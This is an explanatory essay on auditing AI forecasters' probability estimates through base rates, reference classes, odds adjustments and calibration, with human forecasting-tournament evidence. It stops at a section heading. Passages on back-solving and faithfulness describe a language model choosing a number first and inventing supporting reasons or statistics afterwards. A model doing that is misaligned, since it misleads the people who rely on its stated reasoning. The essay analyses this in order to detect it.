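# Making AI probability estimates auditable by separating the base rate from case-specific adjustments

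## What it means to audit a probability estimate

A probability estimate is a number for how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Language models now make such estimates, usually as part of an AI forecaster, which combines a model with a search engine and a program that directs its research. Auditing an estimate means checking how the forecaster reached it and whether it deserves trust. How much an auditor can check depends on what the forecaster wrote down.

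In a hypothetical example, someone asks an AI forecaster whether a bill that would make hospitals publish their prices will pass a state legislature before the session ends in June. The forecaster answers in prose that the chair of the health committee has co-sponsored the bill and voters like the idea, but hospitals are lobbying against it, the calendar is crowded and most such bills die in committee. On balance, it puts the probability at 33%.

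That is a narrative forecast: a discussion of the evidence, then a probability, with no calculation between them. A reader cannot tell how much the chair's support counted. Real ones have the same gap. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, reprint the answer of an OpenAI research agent to the question whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent put the chance of a large enough rise at 30–40%, then suggested that the baseline "might be near 0.5", listed considerations on both sides and settled on 45%. Which of the two numbers it started from is anyone's guess. (The 30–40% is also wrong on the agent's own assumptions: if daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a rise of 0.7% or more has a chance of about 24%.)

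A second forecaster answers the question about the bill with a forecast record, which is a written decomposition of the estimate:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference class | 150 health-care bills that reached a committee in this state or a neighbouring one in the past ten years |
| Base rate | 30 of the 150 passed: 20%, or odds of 0.25 |
| Adjustment | The committee chair is a co-sponsor, according to the legislature's website: odds × 2 |
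| Calculation | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 33% |

The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster compares with the present one, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Here the base rate is the baseline probability, the number a forecast starts from before the forecaster considers any facts about this particular bill. A baseline can also come from a statistical model. For the Apple question, Cao and colleagues' system, AuditForecast, got a baseline of 23.6% by feeding the latest share price and its usual daily variation into a standard model of price movements.

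An adjustment is a stated change to the baseline because of a fact about the present case. The second forecaster applies it to the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20%, for example, gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

The likelihood ratio determines how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of an event. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose committee chairs had co-sponsored 12 of the 30 bills that passed (40%) and 24 of the 120 that failed (20%). The likelihood ratio is 40% ÷ 20% = 2, so a chair's co-sponsorship doubles the odds of passage from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one in three. A direct count gives the same probability, since 12 of the 36 bills co-sponsored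 by a chair passed. Forecasters seldom have such counts, so they use their judgment to choose an odds multiplier, which is meant to approximate the likelihood ratio. Multiplying several odds multipliers together is sound only under certain assumptions about how the facts behind them are related.

One possible error is double counting, where the same information moves the forecast twice. If the forecaster doubles the odds again because the committee has scheduled a hearing, the forecast rises to 50%. But if the committee scheduled the hearing only because the chair backs the bill, the forecaster has counted that backing twice. The baseline can cause the same error. If the forecaster had picked 150 bills that all had a chair's backing, the 20% would already include the effect of that backing, and doubling the odds for it would be a mistake.

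### The outside view and the inside view

The base rate and the adjustment draw on different kinds of information, which Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called distributional and singular in *Intuitive Prediction*. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, figures on how novels sell are distributional information, and the author, style and plot are singular information. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They recommended an "external approach", which treats the problem as one of many, over an "internal approach", which works from the particulars of the case. They later renamed these the outside view and the inside view.

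*Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman noticed the difference. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Fox had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

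Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class gives a forecaster a rough idea of where the answer lies, and that this baseline should anchor further adjustments. According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), forecasters who take the inside view anchor instead on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past.

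A forecast record with a counted base rate gives the outside view in its first lines and the inside view in the adjustments. But a starting probability doesn't represent the outside view just because it comes first. Kahneman and Tversky warned that distributional data, which describe outcomes in similar cases, are not the same as a Bayesian prior, which is the probability someone holds before new evidence arrives, whatever its basis. Some AI forecasters start from a prior that isn't based on distributional data. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes its starting probabilities from historical data where a recent and reliable series exists. Otherwise, it usually asks a language model to estimate them from background knowledge alone, before the model has seen any evidence. This guards against counting the evidence twice, but it leaves an auditor with no list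 of past cases to check.

### Four questions for an auditor

Writing down the parts of an estimate does not make them right, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge about their own system. An auditor can use the record to run four separate checks, and an estimate that passes one may fail another. The auditor can check (1) whether the number follows from the stated parts, (2) whether the stated counts and facts are true, (3) whether those parts caused the number, and (4) whether the base rates and adjustments were good over many questions.

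A reader can check whether the number follows from the parts by redoing the calculation. If the forecaster had listed the same 30 bills out of 150 and the same doubling, but then written 45%, the record would fail this check even if every fact in it were correct. Cao and colleagues print a record with this kind of gap, from AuditForecast's forecast of a baseball game between Seattle and St. Louis in April 2026. The agent listed the two teams' shares of games won, 0.423 and 0.583, and a formula for combining them, and reported a baseline of 47% for Seattle. Two adjustments then raised the forecast to 56%. But the printed formula gives 34% with those inputs, and the same adjustments would raise that only to 43%. The agent noted that it had pulled both shares toward 0.5 because it was early in the season, but not by how much. Although Seattle won, a reader cannot reproduce the step that made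 it the favourite.

An auditor checks the counts and facts against their sources. Suppose the auditor looks up the 150 bills and finds that only 18 passed. The base rate drops to 12%, and the same doubling of the odds now gives 21%. The original forecast was therefore 12 points too high by its own method, even though the forecaster's arithmetic was correct. An auditor can check the facts in narrative forecasts the same way. In the Apple example, one agent gave the company's quarterly revenue as $113 billion and two others gave it as $111 billion, and the auditor can look in the company's accounts to see which is right. Checking sources cannot establish whether the forecaster chose the right cases to count, which is known as the reference class problem.

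It is harder to find out whether the parts caused the number, because a forecaster can back-solve, which means choosing the number first and then finding parts that produce it. Suppose the model finds a betting market that puts the bill at 33%, adopts that figure, and then looks for a reference class and a multiplier that lead to it. The 30 bills did pass, the chair is a co-sponsor, and the arithmetic is right. Yet if the chair withdrew, the model would still answer 33% as long as the market stayed there. The text a language model writes before its answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, is not conclusive evidence, since the model may have produced that text in the same way. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning describes what caused the answer. Testing it takes experiments in which researchers change an input and observe the output.

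A forecaster's design can limit back-solving. In Chen and colleagues' system, the language model judges each piece of evidence without seeing the others or any running total, and ordinary code combines the judgments into the final probability. Anyone can then delete one item and rerun the code to see how far the forecast moves, though this doesn't explain why the model judged an item to be strong evidence. AuditForecast also multiplies mechanically, but a single agent derives the baseline, picks the adjustments and sizes them. As far as I can tell from the design, nothing prevents that agent from sizing a multiplier with an answer already in mind.

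The quality of base rates and adjustments shows only over many questions with known outcomes. The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which carries the name of a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, the author of Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no questions, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, define it as the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For the bill:

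- if it passes, (0.33 − 1)² = 0.45
- if it fails, (0.33 − 0)² = 0.11

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Another measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a third of the events they put at 33% will happen.

The outcome of a single bill is weak evidence about a 33% forecast, which is compatible with either result. Suppose the forecaster starts from a 20% base rate and doubles the odds for each of 90 bills whose chairs are co-sponsors. About 30 of them should pass. If only 21 do, the chair's support was probably worth a multiplier nearer 1.2 than 2, even though all 90 records might have had correct arithmetic, true facts and a faithful account of how the model reached its number. A model that copies a good betting market and invents its reasons afterwards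 can also earn an excellent Brier score, so a good score is no evidence that the model used the base rate and adjustments it stated.

### Why AI forecasts need auditing

AI forecasters can produce more estimates than any human panel could. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. The estimates are also good enough for people to act on. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) ranks several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though it extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more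 direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Readers of these forecasts mostly cannot repeat the research behind them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also says that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, which a probability alone does not show. Some publishers do publish the reasons behind forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets the explanations of three AI systems beside expert and community forecasts, but it presents those explanations as each system supplied them.

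Estimates about distant events are the hardest case, because no one can check them against the outcome for years. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) cannot build a track record on that event itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes scoring them on nearer milestones, and describes extending methods based on track records to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

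In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and nobody can score them before 2040. Until then, readers can check the sources, but they can't recalculate the 7% because the explanation Alexander reprints lists four obstacles without giving a probability for any of them.

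## Choosing a reference class and computing the base rate

A base rate is a fraction, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases go into it, what counts as the event and over what period. The order of those decisions matters, because someone who already knows the rate in every possible class can pick a class for its rate. For a yes-or-no question, this order makes that harder:

1. Fix the resolution rule and the time window. The resolution rule defines what will count as the event. For the bill on hospital prices, it has to settle whether the bill has "passed" if legislators fold its text into the state budget.
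2. List the candidate classes before looking up how often the event happened in any of them.
3. Count the cases and the events in each class under the same resolution rule, and keep the list of cases.
4. Correct the rate for a small sample.
5. Convert the rate to the time window of the question.
6. Record the rejected classes, with their rates and the reason for rejecting each.

Counting cases is most of the work, though it often takes less effort than people expect. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes how Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, took about a day and a half to compile a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts that resembled the war in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes. Errors tend to occur in the denominator. Bills that die in committee make little news, so an AI forecaster that finds its cases with a search engine will probably miss failures and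 overstate the rate at which bills pass. Using the legislature's register of bills avoids this.

### The reference class problem

The forecaster in the earlier example compared the hospital bill with 150 health-care bills. But the bill is also about publishing prices, hospitals oppose it, and a committee chair backs it. Each of these descriptions picks out a different set of past bills with its own rate of passage. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, later named.

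Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it precisely. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the event has a different frequency in each. They illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd were Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that Alfred did not pay is 99% going by the whole crowd, 10% going by the scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. (Taken literally, the counts give the answer away. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people did, so one payer was both, and that can only be Alfred. With 11 payers the puzzle stands.)

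Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, distinguishes the metaphysical question of which number is the real probability from the epistemological question of which number someone should believe and act on. Hájek answers the first by arguing that probability always relates an event to a condition. "10% given that Alfred is a scout" and "33% given that Alfred is Canadian" can both be true, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. Hájek concedes that the second question remains. A forecast record can at least reflect Hájek's answer to the first by always stating the reference class with the base rate.

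### Two classes and two corrections

Suppose the forecaster of the hospital bill considers two more classes. One contains 12 bills from other states to make hospitals publish their prices, of which 2 passed. The other contains 400 bills nationwide that a hospital association publicly opposed, of which 30 passed.

| Class | Passed | Raw rate | (k+1)/(n+2) | Forecast after doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
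| Price bills | 2 of 12 | 16.7% | 21.4% | 35% |
| Opposed bills | 30 of 400 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 14% |

The fourth column corrects for small samples using Laplace's rule of succession, where *k* is the number of events and *n* is the number of cases. The rule adds two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. This gives the right estimate if you thought every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before counting. It also keeps the baseline away from 0% and 100%, which multiplying the odds can't change. If none of the 12 price bills had passed, the formula would give 7%.

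The correction pulls every rate toward 50%, which barely changes the rate for the opposed bills but adds almost five points to the rate for the price bills. Since most bills fail, 50% is a strange target. A forecaster can instead give the imaginary cases the pass rate of a broader class. For example, adding ten imaginary bills that pass at 7.5% turns 2 of 12 into 2.75 of 22, or 12.5%. The number ten is a judgment about how far to trust the broader class, so it belongs in the record too.

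The last column doubles the odds to account for the committee chair's support, as before. The choice of class moves the forecast by 21 points, more than the chair's support does in either row. But the counts are weak evidence that price bills pass more often. If their true rate were also 7.5%, a set of 12 would include two or more passes about 23% of the time.

The time span can also distort a base rate. Suppose 20% of some class of bills pass within a year, and the question allows three months. Dividing by four gives 5%, which is slightly too low because a bill that passes in one quarter can't pass again in the next. The correct calculation starts from the chance that a bill doesn't pass, which is 0.8 for the year and the fourth root of 0.8, or 0.946, for one quarter. The chance of passage within three months is therefore 5.4%. The error from simple scaling grows over longer periods. At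 20% a year, the chance of passage within five years is 67%, but adding the yearly rates gives 100%.

This conversion assumes that a bill still pending has the same chance of passing in every quarter, which isn't true of legislatures. If 20 of 100 bills passed in a year, half of them in the final quarter, then 10 of the 90 bills remaining after nine months would pass, a rate of 11%. When the timing is this uneven, it is better to count only past bills that were still pending at the same point in the session.

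### Narrowing, averaging and weighting

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but narrowing a class leaves fewer cases, which tends to make its statistics less reliable. In Roth and Tolbert's example, a life insurer estimates how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer must include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose them.

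Narrowing the reference class helps most when it uses a feature closely tied to the outcome. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him a coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, but all of them wore uniforms, so she could have seen from Franklin's clothes that he wasn't an attendant.

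Some evidence on narrowing the reference class comes from construction and infrastructure, where planners use past projects to correct cost estimates and the British government requires the method for new transport schemes. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam studied 52 projects and found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer comparable projects, which made the results less reliable. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes on one construction project, ranging from all construction to office finishing works. The method beat two standard alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

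Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle whether to use the price bills or the opposed bills, since neither class contains the other. Their overlap is narrower than both, but it might contain only five bills. A forecaster can instead average the rates of the two classes. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt with instructions for a language model to think of several reference classes before considering the details of the question, estimate the probability for each, and combine them "weighted by how informative they are about this specific case". With equal weights, the average for the two bill classes is 14.6%. If the forecaster considers the price bills three times as informative as the opposed bills, it is 18%. The prompt doesn't define what makes a class informative, so the model has to decide.

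In similarity weighting, the forecaster weights each past case, rather than a whole class, by its resemblance to the present one. The base rate is the total weight of the cases where the event happened divided by the total weight of all cases. Say four of the 12 price bills come from states with similar politics and get a weight of 1, and the other eight get 0.25, for a total of 6. The base rate is 33% (2 ÷ 6) if both bills that passed are among the four, and 8% (0.5 ÷ 6) if both are among the eight. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. By a standard formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights), these 12 bills carry about as much information as 8 equally weighted ones.

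Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested a method of this kind on film revenues and found that it forecast better than regression models. In their other test, on private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. Practitioners seem to lag behind this research. When McKinsey's consultants asked the head of a major film studio how many comparable films he typically used to forecast revenue, he said one, and that the most he had ever used was two.

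According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the weights in similarity-based forecasting come from expert judgment, which makes them the weak point for an auditor. In the bill example, someone who knew which two bills had passed could get a base rate anywhere from 8% to 33% by deciding which states have "similar politics". The forecaster should therefore set the weights before looking at the outcomes and record the weight given to each case.

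### Kahneman and Tversky's corrective procedure

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine a reference class with an expert's impression of the case. It appeared in their 1977 report, which they published in 1979. The procedure predicts a quantity, such as the sales of a book, and has five steps:

1. Select a reference class. For a book, this could be other books by the author, books on the same topic or books of the same general type. The broadest class has the best statistics but may be too mixed, and a new book may sell more or fewer copies than anything its author has written before. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might suit best.
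2. Assess the distribution of outcomes in the class. The expert estimates the average, here 4,000 copies, and the spread, for instance the proportion of books that sell more than 15,000.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is special about this book. The expert says 12,000.
4. Assess how well such estimates predict outcomes. The ideal measure is the correlation between past predictions and results. If no records exist, the analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. An answer of 80% gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
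5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The last step is needed because people tend to make predictions as extreme as their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript better than 95% of its kind predicts sales in the top 5%, as if quality alone determined sales. If impressions had no predictive value, the best forecast for every book would be the class average.

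Choosing a reference class looks impossible for some projects, such as developing a new kind of product, because no two are alike. For these, Kahneman and Tversky suggested using the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets, which may be comparable across technologies even if costs are not.

Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to raise two objections to this procedure. The first is that the expert's estimate already allows for uncertainty. The analyst can test this by asking what share of manuscripts in the class would have impressed the expert more, and what share of books in the class sold more copies than the expert predicted. If the two shares are about equal, the expert has matched the prediction to the impression and has not allowed for uncertainty. The second objection is that the procedure will almost never predict an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but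 they replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional.

They also admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, though their own experience suggested it was feasible. Later experiments found that training people to use base rates improved their accuracy, but the training was broader than these five steps.

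### Picking the class that suits the argument

Critics complain that the outside view lets people win arguments by choosing a convenient reference class. *The Outside View's Domain*, an essay from the rationality forum LessWrong, makes the point with a mock dialogue in which Plato argues that life and death must come from each other because sleep and waking do. When the other speaker objects that the two cases differ, Plato answers that researchers have shown the outside view to predict better than the inside view, and that pointing out differences is just a way to dodge the obvious generalization.

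Plato's mistake is to rely on evidence from a different kind of problem. The evidence for using past cases comes mostly from tasks that resemble one another, such as building roads or finishing software, so it doesn't support an analogy between sleep and death. Even for dams, a reference class does little for cost estimates unless its projects are similar enough, according to a study by Awojobi and Jenkins that Cantarelli and colleagues review. The success of the outside view elsewhere therefore doesn't justify a reference class made of two historical episodes. Anyone using that class has to show that the episodes resemble the case being estimated, which others may dispute.

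Recording the rejected classes partly answers the complaint. If one side in a dispute starts from the price bills and the other from the opposed bills, and both double the odds for the chair's support, a reader can see that the whole gap between 35% and 14% comes from the choice of class. The two sides still have to argue about which class is right.

With many forecasts, the outcomes can help us choose between reference classes. Roth and Tolbert argue that two methods cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of cases while both stay consistent with the evidence, because the cases they disagree on form a reference class of their own. Suppose two forecasters have each covered 1,000 bills, and on 200 of them the first gave about 21% and the second about 8%. The first expects 42 of the 200 to pass and the second expects 16. If 18 pass, the 21% forecasts were too high as a group, and the first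 forecaster has to revise them. The same comparison can then be repeated on any remaining disagreements. I find this the most convincing reply for an AI forecaster that answers thousands of similar questions, but it doesn't help when there are no similar questions to compare.

### When a model should replace the count

A statistical model is a better choice than a count of past cases when the question is whether a quantity will pass a threshold, the current value is known, and past data show how much it usually varies. For example, when Cao and colleagues' AuditForecast estimated the chance that Apple's stock would close above $300, the price was $296.71. The fraction of past days on which Apple closed above $300 would be a useless baseline because it ignores how close the price already was.

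AuditForecast assumed that the logarithm of the price would move by a normally distributed amount, with no drift up or down. Reaching $300 required a rise of 1.1%. The typical daily movement, or volatility, was 1.53%, so the threshold was 0.72 standard deviations away, and a normal variable lands that far above its mean 23.6% of the time. AuditForecast's record includes everything a reader needs to reproduce this figure: the price and the time of the quote, the threshold, the volatility and its source, the number of trading days left, the assumed drift and the shape of the distribution.

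A reader can also use those inputs to see which ones matter. The 1.53% was the average of 1.468%, from the previous 20 trading days, and 1.593%, from option prices. Using only the first would have given a baseline of 22.6%, and using only the second would have given 24.4%. The starting price mattered more. AuditForecast used an overnight quote, and using the previous day's close of $297.84 instead would have raised the baseline to 32%.

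Another of AuditForecast's records doesn't give the spread needed to compute its baseline. The question was whether the singer Olivia Dean would get more than 206 million streams in a week, according to the music-data company Luminate. The agent multiplied 21.28 million daily Spotify streams by seven to get 149 million, and assumed that the worldwide total is typically 1.45 to 1.55 times the Spotify figure. That gives a range of 216 to 231 million, all above the threshold, yet the baseline is 72%. The record describes the spread only as "moderate variance". Readers shouldn't have to work backward to find that a standard deviation of about 0.2 around a ratio of 1.5 would produce 72%.

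Using a model also involves choosing a reference class. Measuring volatility over the previous 20 trading days treats those days as the comparable past, and a 250-day window might give a different answer. Roth and Tolbert point out more generally that training a statistical model amounts to grouping similar cases automatically. The model can still be checked against a simple count, which for Apple is the fraction of past trading days on which the stock rose by 1.1% or more.

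Cao and colleagues also tested whether an agent should choose its model before or after gathering information. On 37 events, choosing first gave baselines with a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.088 for searching first, and needed about half as many searches. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the advice to list candidate classes before looking up their rates.

### How language models choose their classes

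Whether a model counts past cases depends largely on its instructions. AuditForecast's prompt instructs the agent to compute a quantitative model if one naturally applies, and otherwise to rely on "the best available qualitative assessment of the current situation". It doesn't require a list of past cases, so on a question like the hospital bill, an agent could follow the prompt exactly and still start from a guess. Schoenegger and colleagues ask for reference classes in their prompt, but only with an estimated probability for each one, not the cases or a source.

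A model can answer prompts like these with invented statistics. "30 of 400" looks the same whether the model went through 400 bills, remembered the figure from an article or made it up. A code tool doesn't solve this. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its forecasting agents one for tasks that include estimating base rates. Such a tool can divide 30 by 400 correctly even if no one counted the 400 bills.

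Models may also choose differently from one run to the next. Ye and colleagues point out that an agent picks its own searches and documents, so repeated runs on the same question and date can follow different research paths. Those paths can turn up different cases and so produce different base rates. Cao and colleagues found a related inconsistency across questions about share prices. Nearly 92% of AuditForecast's baselines for these questions used the same kind of model, but the agents took their volatility figures from different sources. Because the questions differed, this doesn't show how much a baseline would vary if the same question were asked again.

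Someone building a forecaster can measure how much the base rate calculation varies by running each question several times and comparing the class, the number of events and the number of cases in each run. The output format needs a separate field for each. AuditForecast's format has one free-text field for the reasoning behind the baseline and another field for the resulting probability, so a program can easily compare the final baselines but has to extract the choice of class from the prose. With separate fields for the class, the counts, the list of cases and the rejected classes, a reader can trace a change in the baseline from 8% to 21% between runs to a switch from opposed bills to price bills.

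## What experiments with human forecasters show about base rates and decomposition

Kahneman and Tversky recommended reference classes before anyone had tested whether forecasters who used them did better. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran the largest test decades later. From 2011 to 2015, five university-based teams competed in its tournaments to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

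*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's success to four things: training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, elite teams of superforecasters, and better algorithms for combining forecasts. Of these, training bears most directly on base rates. The project assigned forecasters to training at random, so a gap in accuracy between trained and untrained forecasters is good evidence that the training worked.

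### The Good Judgment Project's training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012. They chose which questions to answer and could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Questions stayed open for about three months on average. The project paid volunteers for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

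In the first year, each volunteer received probability training, scenario training or no training. Probability training taught people to consider reference classes, average estimates from several sources, extrapolate trends and watch for errors such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Each module took about 45 minutes.

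*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) follows the training through all four years. By the third year it had become a course called CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its ten principles. The C stands for comparison classes, the course's name for reference classes. Forecasters were told to name relevant classes and calculate their base rates. The rest of CHAMPS covers hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems and selecting questions. KNOW covers politics: powerful people, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and wildcards. The designers always intended the training to take an hour at most.

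| Year | Training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined module | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for the event and for its absence. For yes-or-no questions, halving the scores converts them to the more familiar scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the first-year score improved from 0.21 to 0.19, which is a lot for 45 minutes of reading.

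Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. This filter is a slight concern because trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year, so it may have removed more half-hearted people from the trained group. But Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit from training in the first two years when they analysed almost everyone outside the prediction markets. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, but the benefit remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for that.

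Mellers and colleagues thought that reference classes might help most soon after a question opened, before much news had arrived. The results only partly fit this idea. In the first year, training improved forecasts made in the first week, in the middle and in the last week. In the second year, the benefit was statistically significant only in the middle. In the first week of that year's questions, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38), while superforecasters scored 0.25.

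A sensible base rate can still produce a very poor score on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed without a deadly clash. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, and untrained people working alone averaged 1.31. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 1.28, so the trained teams scored worse because they had lowered the probability, even though doing so was reasonable.

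### Which principles went with better forecasts

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick the CHAMPS KNOW principles behind each written explanation. They ticked at least one principle for 69% of 6,714 explanations, but ticked comparison classes for only 580 (about 9%).

The forecasts with those 580 explanations were the most accurate, with an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts whose explanations had no box ticked and 0.49 for those explained by untrained forecasters. Mathematical models and selecting questions came next, at 0.26 each. When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better accuracy. Post-mortems and other perspectives were significantly linked to worse accuracy.

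Chang and colleagues point out that people usually conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong, so the link between post-mortems and poor accuracy doesn't show that post-mortems make forecasts worse. The link between comparison classes and good accuracy could be misleading in a similar way if forecasters mostly cite base rates on questions they already understand well. The analysis also treats the explanations as independent, although one forecaster may have written dozens of them, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

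### Reference classes in written explanations

People often describe their own reasoning incorrectly, so the boxes they tick may not show how they reasoned. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse forecasters' explanations instead. An earlier manuscript of the paper, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, sets out the method and results.

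The researchers took 100 questions and picked two explanations for each, one with a reference class and one without. They used these to train a classifier that scores how likely an explanation is to contain a reference class, from 0 to 1. It uses words such as "year", "last", "average" and "than". When one of the researchers graded over 300 other explanations blind, the grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the classifier's scores, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

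The standard for a reference class was also loose. In the manuscript's example of the outside view, a forecaster considering a question on North Korean missiles noted that the last known launch of that type was in 2017. That history is relevant, but it has no denominator, so it would not count as a base rate in a forecast record.

Karvetski and colleagues applied the classifier to two samples, using only each person's first explanation on a question. One sample contained 27,507 explanations by 485 people whom IARPA recruited for a 2019 tournament through Mechanical Turk, an online piecework marketplace. The other contained 69,263 explanations from the four years of the Good Judgment Project. In both, people whose explanations scored higher for reference classes tended to forecast better. The correlation was 0.18 in the 2019 sample and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project, or about 3% and 10%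 of the variation in accuracy between people. Weighing conflicting considerations, which the researchers call dialectical complexity, correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.20 and 0.28.

In the project's fourth year, the classifier's scores predicted accuracy better than the ticked boxes did (0.33 against 0.15). The two measures of reference-class use had a correlation of only 0.29.

Superforecasters used reference classes modestly more than other forecasters. For explanations of equal length, the classifier's scores for reference-class use were about 0.02 higher for superforecasters than for other trained teams, and 0.06 higher than for untrained people working alone. Superforecasters also wrote longer explanations, which tended to score higher. Putting the fourth-year word counts into the researchers' regression gives a score of roughly 0.31 for a typical superforecaster's explanation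 and 0.20 for an untrained individual's. These scores can't be read as the share of explanations that used a reference class, because the classifier was trained on a sample in which exactly half did.

### Why the correlation does not show that base rates caused the accuracy

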